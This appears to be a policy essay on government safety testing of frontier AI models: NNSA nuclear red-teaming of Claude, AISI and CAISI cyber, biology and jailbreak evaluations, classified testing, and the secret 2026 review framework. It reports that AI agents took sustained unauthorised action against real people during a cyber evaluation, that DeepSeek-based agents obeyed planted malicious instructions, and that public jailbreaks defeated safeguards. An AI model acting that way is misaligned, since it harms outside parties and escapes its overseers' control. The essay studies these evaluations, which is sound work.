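Nobody outside the government can check the argument's premise. Companies train models on enormous amounts of web text, which may include leaked documents or details published by mistake. Anthropic's staff couldn't recognise such a passage as secret, and NNSA's staff may not point it out to them. The obvious way to find out is to compare a model's answers with classified facts. If Khlaaf is right, NNSA's tests would be the evidence for it.

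Even if the premise is true, it may not protect anyone, as Morland's article and Phillips's student design suggest. Zhang and Henderson quote Phillips calling himself a "below-average" physics student. Khlaaf could fairly answer that nobody built either man's design. A model can also write a design that sounds confident but is wrong, and a user without expert knowledge would not notice. Still, a filter that keeps people from getting a plausible design has some value, even if most such designs would fail.

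Another reply is that the classifier sorts users' requests and does not depend on what Claude can answer. If someone spends weeks asking how to build a warhead, that is useful to know even if every answer is poor. This defence is sound, but it justifies the classifier only as a way to detect suspicious users, which is less than a guarantee that Claude won't help build a weapon. It also raises a privacy question about who learns that a user has been flagged.

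The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reached part of Khlaaf's conclusion through workshops it held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Its *Research Update* (2026), published on 30 January, concludes that the main obstacle for a malicious actor is getting high-quality nuclear material, and that knowledge matters less. It therefore suggests that testing and strengthening the security of nuclear sites may be a better focus than the abilities of AI models.

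There are three reasons to discount this conclusion somewhat. The Forum's members sell AI models and benefit if the solution lies elsewhere. The workshops deliberately left out weapons development because it requires classified information, so they could not assess the value of design knowledge. And the point about material applies much more to terrorists than to states that already have it. With those caveats, the conclusion is probably right. It suggests that NNSA's tests matter most for Anthropic's ASL-4 threshold, which concerns help for a state programme, although public discussion tends to focus on a lone bomb-maker.

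Khlaaf's objection also weakens as models get better at reasoning, and that improvement makes the 2024 and 2025 results a poor guide to current models. NNSA has not published those results, so the public can't use them even as a baseline.

### Whether other developers adopted the method

Anthropic intended others to copy its approach and promised to share it with the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. That is plausible for the software, since a classifier works on text and it makes little difference which model produced it. Copying the whole method also takes time from NNSA experts, who have to check the labels.

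By late 2026 no other developer appeared to have announced a nuclear filter built from NNSA's indicators. The Frontier Model Forum's January update links to Anthropic's work as one example of a safeguard but names no company that has followed it. Other developers could be adopting such filters without announcing them. The Forum explains in its description of the *AI-Nuclear Workstream* that publications on nuclear threats may be hazardous and that it releases material only after experts have reviewed it.

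The Forum's workshops have also moved to a somewhat different problem, concentrating on the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities. Experts there worried that AI could piece together public information about a site's layout or supply chain, help plan an attack, or write convincing messages to deceive staff. NNSA's indicators concern weapons development, so a filter built from them might miss all of this. For example, a question about a plant's delivery schedule has no nuclear content and could also come from a truck driver. The Forum acknowledged that it is hard to identify knowledge in this area that is harmful by itself, which makes a classifier much harder to build than one for weapons design.

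It plans to develop evaluations for nuclear security that use no classified information, which companies could run themselves and share freely. These evaluations could not replace NNSA's tests, because they could not cover weapons design, but they would apply to developers that have never worked with NNSA.

### What NNSA has tested since

Anthropic is the only developer whose models NNSA is publicly known to have red-teamed for nuclear risk. NNSA's laboratories also work with OpenAI. Los Alamos National Laboratory has run an OpenAI reasoning model on its classified Venado supercomputer since 2025, and NNSA (2025) describes this as a way to speed up national security research. Physicists who use a model for weapons work will learn a lot about its knowledge of the subject, but this counts as an evaluation only if someone collects and scores their observations. Los Alamos has also worked with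 OpenAI on an evaluation study, but that study concerned biological threats.

The political dispute over Anthropic then put even the Claude tests in doubt. In late February 2026, after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of its models, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Agencies that relied on it got six months to phase it out, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. A week later, Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the dispute could affect NNSA's work with the company.

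Read literally, the order covered the tests, since red-teamers can't question a model without using it. That would be strange, because the public keeps using Claude whether or not the government buys it, and NNSA's reasons for testing don't depend on the Pentagon's opinion of the company. A ban on a supplier should explicitly exempt safety testing.

On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, sided with Anthropic against the wider federal restrictions, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's separate decision to treat the company as a supply chain risk, as MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports. NNSA is part of the Energy Department, so the California ruling appears to be the one that applies to it, and the agency may be free to continue testing Claude. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has publicly confirmed whether the tests stopped in the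 spring, or which Claude model the agency tested last.

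## Testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks

NNSA has published almost nothing about how Claude answered its questions. The AI Safety Institute could publish much more about cyber and biological risk because it tested models outside the classified environment, mostly with public questions. In late 2024, the institute and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published long technical reports on two models they had tested before release, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both models are long out of date, but the reports are still a good guide to how government testers work and what a classified test would need to do better.

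### How the institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave Anthropic their initial findings on the upgraded Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. The tests covered biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests. Before the full set, staff tried the model on practice tasks and read the transcripts for signs that a badly worded prompt or faulty software was lowering its performance. The institutes did not test safeguards for o1, perhaps because the copy they tested did not yet have all of them.

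Most of the cyber tasks were "capture the flag" exercises, which come from hacking contests. The player must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. These exercises are easy to score because the submitted text is either right or wrong. The model worked as an agent, meaning that software sent it a description of the task, then repeatedly ran the command it proposed on a virtual computer and returned the result.

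AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 tasks from four professional-level contests. It gave each model ten attempts at every task, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. This rule is sensible because attackers can usually try again, but it raises scores. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt would solve it within ten attempts about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10).

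UK AISI used 47 tasks, 15 public and 32 private. Experts rated each task by the skill a person would need to solve it. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with no security training, an "apprentice" has one to three years of experience in security, and a "practitioner" has three to ten. The scale goes up to the skill of a well-resourced state, but UK AISI had no tasks at the state levels.

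| Cyber test | Tasks | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model, November 2024 | o1 | Best comparison model, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (AISI) | 40 | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Technical non-expert (UK AISI) | 29 in November | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Apprentice (UK AISI) | 14, then 13 | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |

Each figure is the share of tasks that a model solved in at least one of ten attempts. For o1's apprentice score, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) give 46% in their summary and 36% in the detailed results. The lower figure is probably right, since 46% is Sonnet's score in the detailed results.

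### What the scores showed

Most of the gaps in the table amount to one or two tasks. On Cybench, where each task is worth 2.5 points, the upgraded Sonnet solved 13 tasks and the best competing model solved 14. On UK AISI's apprentice tasks, the upgraded Sonnet solved five and the older version four. Sonnet's own scores also changed between the two reports, from 32.5% to 35% on Cybench and from 36% to 46% on the apprentice tasks. A three-point difference is therefore noise, and officials would be wrong to treat it as progress or reassurance.

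o1's lead on Cybench is more convincing. It solved every task that any other model solved and three that none of them did, all in cryptography. But with only 40 tasks the standard error was 8 points, and o1 did worse than Sonnet on UK AISI's easiest tasks.

The time the fastest human team took to solve a Cybench task is a rough measure of its difficulty. The upgraded Sonnet reliably solved tasks that took the fastest teams up to about 20 minutes, and the hardest task it ever solved had taken them 75 minutes. Some of the contest tasks took the fastest teams several hours, and one took more than a day.

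UK AISI also looked at how much human help a model would need on tasks it had failed. In one task that required exploiting three software flaws, Sonnet consistently found two of them but could not complete the central step, even with hints. This testing is slow, but it is closer to how a criminal would use a model as an assistant.

For biology, AISI used five of the eight parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory work. The five parts have 1,166 questions on tasks such as interpreting a DNA sequence or finding the fault in an experimental procedure. PhD-level biologists had already been given the questions in earlier research. Sonnet did significantly worse than the biologists on cloning, procedures and figures, and about as well on tables. It did slightly better than them on DNA and protein sequences, but only with sequence-analysis software. o1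 without tools also did worse than the biologists on everything except tables.

UK AISI withheld its biology findings from both reports, which suggests that even tests that use no classified information can produce results a government prefers not to publish.

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that publicly available jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals, got past the safeguards in most cases. UK AISI got the same result with a mixture of public and private jailbreaks. Neither institute treated this as a reason to stop the release. They warned that their findings were preliminary and should not be taken as a sign that a model was safe or fit to release.

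The software development tests are relevant here because a model that can't attack a network might still help someone build another model that can. AISI gave Sonnet nine tasks that involved improving an AI model's quality or speed. On a scale where 0% is the starting model and 100% is the best human result, Sonnet averaged 57% and the best comparison model averaged 48%, though Sonnet's lead over its predecessor was not statistically significant.

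### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

After AISI became CAISI, its published evaluations focused on Chinese models. President Trump had directed the center in his AI Action Plan to evaluate them and publish the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from 30 September 2025, compares three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were private tests that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies.

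The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

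The jailbreak figures matter less than they seem to for DeepSeek's models, because the company publishes its weights and anyone with some skill can train the refusals away. An open-weight model's capabilities are a better guide to its danger than its resistance to jailbreaks.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI's numbers support the general claim, but the Commerce Department both ran the test and had a political interest in that conclusion. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) notes that CAISI did not test DeepSeek's newest model, V3.2, which was probably too recent to include.

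CAISI next tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released in November 2025. CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model at the time, though only modestly better than DeepSeek's V3.1. Kimi and V3.1 each solved 40% of the Cybench tasks, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in real software, Kimi scored 50.5%, compared with 66.7% for Anthropic's Opus 4.

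The most careful of these published comparisons came in the spring of 2026, when CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI used a method from school testing, in which each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability of success depends on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

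CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together from every model's results, then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12.5 times as high, so it would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

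The eight-month figure is an equally weighted average across cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Only cyber directly concerns a threat, and CAISI did not test for help with biological or chemical weapons. An agency estimating how soon a hostile group could download a free model with GPT-5.5's hacking abilities needs the lag for cyber alone, which may not be eight months.

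CAISI also assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in the summer of 2026. CAISI and UK AISI tested the cyber abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that the model trailed the leading American models.

### What has been published on American models since 2024

NIST's list of the center's news and reports runs into the autumn of 2026, and no evaluation report on it after o1's has an American model as its subject. The newest public scores for American models come from comparisons with Chinese models. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the tasks in CAISI's own set of 285 difficult hacking exercises, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 46%, and DeepSeek solved 32%. CAISI published the American scores to put DeepSeek's in context, so they came without any judgement of how dangerous GPT-5.5 might be.

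The testing itself continued. By May 2026, NIST had counted more than 40 evaluations but had published reports on only a handful. Developers sometimes describe the others. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* explains how both institutes tested several versions of the filters that block jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found a range of weaknesses before and after release, which Anthropic used to strengthen the filters. This is good evidence that the testing was useful, though Anthropic chose which findings to report.

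The center was renamed again in the autumn of 2026, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that it had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had begun asking why in August. The claim that it stopped publishing fits NIST's list for American models but can't be quite right for Chinese ones, because the list has an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August.

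UK AISI's results give a better idea of how far American models have come. In 2024, every model it tested failed three tasks rated at practitioner level or above. By the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 99% of practitioner tasks and 71.4% of expert ones in UK AISI's newer set of 95, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026). The two sets differ, so the scores can't be compared exactly, but the improvement is clear. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models then exceeded that trend.

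### Biology and chemistry beyond multiple choice

AISI acknowledged that multiple-choice questions are a weak test of biological risk. Someone may be able to pick the right answer from a list but not produce it unaided, or write out a correct procedure but fail to carry it out in the lab. The institute recommended "uplift" studies, in which testers compare how well people do practical laboratory work with and without a model's help.

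In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a study in which experts and novices would carry out a harmless procedure made up of standard laboratory tasks, with help from GPT-4o. The model could process images and audio as well as text, so a novice could show it a flask and ask what had gone wrong. Los Alamos had laboratories and biologists that neither OpenAI nor AISI could easily have supplied. The announcement described the study's design but gave no results, because the experiment had not yet begun.

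The harmless procedure is sensible because the main question is whether a model can teach hands-on skill, and much of that skill carries over from one kind of laboratory work to another. But a novice who learns to grow ordinary bacteria has not learned the steps specific to a weapon, and only a more sensitive test could show whether a model helps with those.

The public record on chemistry is smaller and more recent. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI developed with the center and released in October 2026. Experts wrote its 600 questions, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate. The best reached roughly 67%.

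Scale's more worrying finding was that models usually answered questions even when they recognised that the questions had harmful uses, and their willingness to answer did not match the balance of risk and benefit. This is a problem with safeguards, so a developer could probably reduce it without making the model less knowledgeable.

NIST's consortium of outside organisations also has a chemical and biological security group that will share ideas about measurement, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). This may produce better methods, but a forum open to outside companies is not a suitable place to discuss intelligence about a terrorist group.

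### What is known about the classified tests

NSM-25 required the NSA to be able to run classified cyber tests by February 2025. Some of its work with the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) is public. For the o1 evaluation, cyber experts from the NSA and CISA read transcripts of the model's attempts and assessed how realistic the tasks were and what o1's strengths and limits would mean for real attacks. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes did not publish these opinions with the scores, though the opinions were arguably more valuable.

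In December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement on frontier models and cryptography. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that American developers had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded there was no immediate and widespread threat. They did not say which systems were affected.

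This is about as much as the public can expect to learn from a serious finding. It shows that the NSA judges what models can do in its own field, but it doesn't show that the agency's tests would have found what the companies discovered. Neither the transcript review nor the statement includes a score from a classified test or the name of a model that the NSA has tested on a classified system.

NSM-25 called for a roadmap for classified tests of AI models for chemical and biological risks by May 2025 and a pilot at the Energy Department by July 2025. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the roadmap was to set the scope, scale and priority of the tests and explain how agencies could protect sensitive information and sustain the methods. It was to go to the president's national security adviser, and those provisions did not require the departments to publish it.

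The lack of public information therefore proves little either way. Someone with the authority to check should ask for the roadmap's date, the name of the facility hosting the pilot, and the date the pilot first completed a test of a named model.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives CAISI the task of leading unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks. But CAISI's May 2026 agreements with developers also support classified testing. Most likely, CAISI gets the model and cleared staff from other agencies run the classified tests. NIST announced the agreements without reporting any tests under them, so it is unclear whether this works in practice.

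### What classified information adds

Classified information can improve a test in three ways, though how much each helps depends on the subject. Testers can use threat intelligence to identify which questions matter, because it shows what hostile groups are attempting and where they get stuck. Real targets, or close copies of them, make the tasks realistic. Expert answer keys let testers score answers that nobody outside the government can check.

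| Subject | Threat intelligence | Real targets | Answer keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Which stages of an attack hostile groups want to automate | Copies of military or utility networks, and software flaws that the public doesn't know about | Rarely needed, because an attack either works or fails |
| Biological | Which practical obstacles have stopped hostile groups | Secret weaknesses in detection and medical defences | Unpublished results from defensive research |
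| Chemical | Which materials and methods hostile groups have looked for | Secret weaknesses in detection and protective equipment | Unpublished results from defensive research |

Cyber tests benefit most from realistic targets. In a capture-the-flag exercise, players know that someone has planted a flaw, but a defended network may have no obvious flaw, and its staff will react if they notice an intruder. The NSA can also judge whether defenders would notice a working attack, which capturing a flag doesn't show.

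In biology, a good deal of the dangerous knowledge is in scientific journals, and no law automatically classifies it as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapon designs. University scientists can therefore score most of a model's answers. Classified tests would add most by using intelligence these scientists lack about which groups are trying to make a weapon and what has stopped them. If intelligence showed that a group kept failing at one ordinary laboratory skill, testers could build an unclassified uplift study around that skill, but they would have to test several other skills as well to disguise the reason.

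Because of the secrecy, other scientists can't check a classified benchmark, so a badly written question may stay in it for years. The experts who could correct it may not have clearances. The developer, which could fix the problem, can't be shown any question drawn from intelligence.

Agencies should do most cyber and biological testing in the open and use the classified environment only for the few questions that depend on intelligence or real targets. They should not classify a whole test just because part of it needs secrets. Nuclear testing is different because the answers themselves are secret.

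### Testers who miss what a model can do

The most common error is probably underestimating a model because testers did not get its best performance. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its output. Staff rewrote prompts and added ways for it to recover from mistakes, but warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher. In the Sonnet test, UK AISI found faults in its own software, and scores rose when it fixed two of them.

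Scores can also depend on the budget for each task. Halving Sonnet's limit from 100 messages to 50 lowered its success rate by less than one percentage point, so a higher limit would probably have changed little. But o1 was still solving new tasks at message counts where the other models had levelled off, so its score of 45% is better read as a minimum. Both institutes also spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and an intelligence service would be willing to spend more.

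An official who receives a reassuring result should ask for the scores at several budgets. If scores were still rising at the largest budget tested, the testers have not found the model's limit. It also helps to know how many people worked on improving the prompts and for how long, because a team that spent two days on a model will miss things that thousands of users find in the first month.

A classified environment makes this error more likely, because the model may have to run without its usual tools or help from the developer's engineers. If it scores 60% on a set of unclassified tasks outside that environment and 45% on the same tasks inside it, the set-up caused the 15-point drop, and every classified result should be read with that drop in mind.

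### Questions the model has already seen

Developers train models on huge collections of web pages. If these include public test questions and their solutions, a model can score well from memory. UK AISI found that models scored slightly lower on its private cyber tasks than on its public ones, possibly for this reason. The two sets of tasks were too small and too different to be sure, and UK AISI thought its broad conclusions still held.

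The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation is a starker example. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, which included two non-public tests, it performed like GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. Memorised questions could explain part of the difference, but so could DeepSeek choosing benchmarks that favoured its model. To avoid selecting benchmarks based on their results, CAISI committed to its list before it saw any.

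Keeping the questions private makes test results more trustworthy, and US agencies have begun to do this. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST will grade models on data that nobody else has. Scale also kept the DualChem questions private. Private questions can still leak through the developer's logs, so a test is most trustworthy the first time it is used, unless the testers run the model on their own computers.

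### Taking a benchmark for real-world harm

The institutes did not test several stages of a real attack, including deceiving staff and staying hidden in a network, so a model's 45% success rate on contest tasks does not measure an attacker's chance of success when using it. A model that does four stages very well but fails at the fifth may help a professional who can do the fifth alone, and do nothing for a beginner.

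AISI's biology questions covered ordinary research skills and deliberately left out knowledge of weapons. Sonnet's weak results on cloning therefore don't show that it would be unable to help with weapons, and its strong results on DNA sequences are little cause for alarm. Once models match human experts on such a test, it no longer helps measure risk, and testers need to move to practical studies.

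The best way to check a benchmark is to compare its results with what happens after the model is released. If a model scores highly on hacking tasks but criminals use it for little except phishing emails, the benchmark is measuring abilities that attackers don't yet need or can't yet use. The institutes recommended collecting this kind of evidence. Classified testers are unusually well placed to do so because their colleagues in intelligence may know what hostile groups are using.

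### When a safety test looks like an attack

NSM-25 called for safeguards because other countries could mistake a secret biological or chemical test for weapons work. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 permits work for protective and peaceful purposes, so the purpose of a test matters, but classification hides that purpose from other countries.

Planners can reduce the risk of such a test by writing down its defensive purpose before it starts, having treaty lawyers approve the plan, and using harmless substitutes for any laboratory work. They should also set a point at which testing stops. Once testers know that a model crosses a threshold of dangerous help, improving its answer further adds little to the finding and leaves the government holding a dangerous document. Fine-tuning needs particular care because it creates a more dangerous model than the one the company sold, and someone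 then has to guard or destroy it.

A cyber test can also turn into an attack. UK AISI has disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. If an agent the NSA was testing did the same to a foreign company, that company's government would have little reason to believe it was an accident.

In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents of this kind. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, confirming that the agents are contained before work resumes, and notifying the government. Running an agent on a classified network without an internet connection removes its easiest way out, but risk remains because the other computers on that network belong to the government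 and hold secrets, and an agent good at breaking into systems would be starting from the inside.

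## Reporting results that cannot be published

Most of the people a classified test result concerns are not allowed to read it. The testers still have to tell the developer enough to fix the model and tell officials enough to decide whether to act. They should also give the public some account, all without disclosing the questions, the correct answers or the intelligence behind them. In 2026 the White House kept the rules of a testing process secret as well as its results.

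### Who learns what

| Who | What they usually learn | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Every question, answer and score | What the company does afterwards |
| White House | A summary and a recommendation | Transcripts and the testers' doubts |
| Other agencies | The conclusion, with details for cleared staff who need them | How the testers reached the conclusion |
| Developer | General scores and guidance, with more for cleared staff | The questions and the correct answers |
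| Congress | What agencies choose to brief or committees demand | Anything nobody thought to ask about |
| Public | That a test took place, if someone mentions it | Nearly everything else |

People shorten a result each time they pass it on, and they tend to cut the caveats first. "We found no serious help with weapons, but the model ran without its tools and we had nine days" can easily become "no serious risk" by the time it reaches a president's adviser. The testing agency can guard against this by attaching the same few lines on test conditions to every version of the summary, however short.

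CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think the arrangement might bring the center more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The informality is worrying because such reports may leave no record of what the testers originally found.

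Members of Congress need no clearance to receive classified results, though their staff do. In practice, lawmakers learned about one of the year's main changes from the press. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing its reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about "reports" of that instruction. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, also relied on "public reporting" when he asked the Commerce Department in August why CAISI had been blocked from publishing and had removed documents about its testing agreements.

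### How a finding reaches the developer

An agency can share the most by briefing the developer's cleared staff in a secure room, where it can show them the questions and answers that worried it. But if an engineer then goes back to work and asks her colleagues to make the model refuse questions about one particular laboratory step, she reveals that the step matters. Before she leaves the briefing, she and the testers should agree on an instruction she may repeat, such as strengthening refusals across a whole subject. That instruction will be broader than the problem, so the model will probably refuse some harmless questions as well.

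The agency can also rewrite the finding at a lower classification level. Intelligence agencies routinely do this with a "tear line", a mark in a report below which the text can be shared more widely. Below the line, the author leaves out the sources and exact details and keeps what the reader needs to act. NNSA did much the same for a whole year of testing with its list of nuclear warning signs, which Anthropic's uncleared staff could read.

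An unclassified companion report, open to everyone, could give the model version, the test dates, which safeguards were on, the number of tasks, the scoring rule and the result in broad bands. Reviewers would have to check each report against the earlier ones, since reports on successive models might together reveal which ability began to worry the testers and when.

The last route is the developer's own system card. It costs the agency nothing, but the company chooses the words.

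### What developers and agencies disclose about the same tests

Anthropic's May 2025 system card describes NNSA's nuclear tests in a single paragraph, and NNSA has published no results from them. Anthropic disclosed more about the government's tests of its jailbreak filters, but CAISI has not published a report on those tests.

In 2026 some developers disclosed only that they had cooperated. Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive" (CBS News). Neither statement covered what the testers looked for or found. Agencies disclose even less. The center's last report devoted to an American model was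 the one on o1.

A developer can benefit from the secrecy of test results even without abusing it. If a company writes that government testers raised no major concerns, a tester who knows otherwise can't contradict it in public without disclosing a classified finding. An access agreement should therefore let the agency approve every sentence the company publishes about the agency's testing. Approval could look like an endorsement of the model, so the two sides would do well to agree on standard wording that gives the model version, the test dates and the subjects tested, but no verdict on the model.

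### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August 2026, a White House official said that agencies had finished on time the voluntary framework that the June order called for and were discussing next steps with industry (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft. The White House did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026).

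The next day officials reviewed the framework with companies that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Accounts differ on how open the meeting was, though they may both be right. Forlini's sources mentioned various smaller companies, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself.

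What outsiders know of the contents comes from leaks, most of which Nolan collected:

- The framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either term.
- Companies should submit a version as close as possible to the one they will launch.
- Officials from several parts of the administration run the review, and no single agency is in charge.
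- The model stays in a high-security environment during the review, with a detailed log of who uses it.
- The developer's employees would have limited access to the model.

The last point could mean that a company must stop using its own unreleased model while the government examines it, which would be important because a model can do harm inside the company. It may only mean that employees can't access the government's copy. Nobody can tell which is right without the text.

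People with differing political views objected to the decision not to publish. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute complained to Nolan's readers of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent in September by more than 25 organisations, asks the White House for the text. The signatories include both R Street and the consumer group Public Citizen, which seldom agree about regulation.

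The White House gave its clearest answer before most of these complaints. Trump's order classifies the cyber benchmarks but not the framework, and the official who spoke to Axios did not claim otherwise. The official said that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone". CBS News got no reply to its repeated requests for comment in September.

### The lawsuit and the 60 pages

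The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency refuses. On 1 September it sued four government bodies (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It asked the court to order the release of all non-exempt records by the end of September, along with a Vaughn index, a list describing each withheld record and the reason for withholding it.

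The White House science office responded quickly with 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials who had taken part. On 30 October, Cairncross's office refused to release the rest, despite an agreement reached with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

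The index is more informative than the redacted pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes its contents:

| Record | Length | Date | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages | 31 July 2026 | National security, a cybersecurity statute, internal deliberation or privilege |
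| Draft executive order, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 pages | 24 May 2026 | Internal deliberation or privilege |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could have a model early | 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security, the same statute, confidential business information |

The earliest message is from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished and one day before OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The government was apparently clearing partners for early access before it had written the rules for doing so.

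The national security claim is also hard to reconcile with what the official told Axios in August, because that exemption protects only information properly classified under an executive order. The seven pages may include some classified material, such as the threshold for a covered model. Someone may also have classified the document later. Executive Order 13526 allows this after a request has come in, but only document by document and under a senior official's direction. The official may also have been imprecise.

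None of these explains well why the government could not release any part of it. The framework was supposed to set requirements for confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property, and companies have to know the requirements to follow them. If the whole text was classified, every company employee who read it would have needed a clearance. The government claims in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", a phrase that falls between the "serious" damage the order uses to define Secret and the "exceptionally grave" damage it uses to define Top Secret.

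Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November. Cairncross lost his post later that month, and Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* names Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as his successor. The administration could publish the framework without waiting for a judge. It had released nothing of substance by the time of the refusal except the index and the redacted pages.

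### The case for secrecy

A published test stops working because developers can train models on the questions. A company that knew the exact threshold could also submit a version that falls just below it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that detailed cyberattack benchmarks could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems.

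The names of trusted partners are also sensitive. A list of the organisations that have an unreleased model could help someone steal it, since some of them may guard it less well than its developer does. The government's stated reason for withholding the names is that it derived them from customer lists that companies supplied in confidence. Companies might share less if they expected those lists to become public.

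A column in Semafor offers a milder defence of secrecy, arguing that there isn't much to hide yet because nobody can certify a frontier model as safe and the private sector knows more about AI safety than the government does. On this view, the review mainly gives officials a head start on cyber attack and defence, which they would keep private anyway. This may well describe the programme accurately, but it is a poor argument for secrecy. If the review does not certify safety, the public should know that before a company mentions the review to reassure its customers.

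### The case against it

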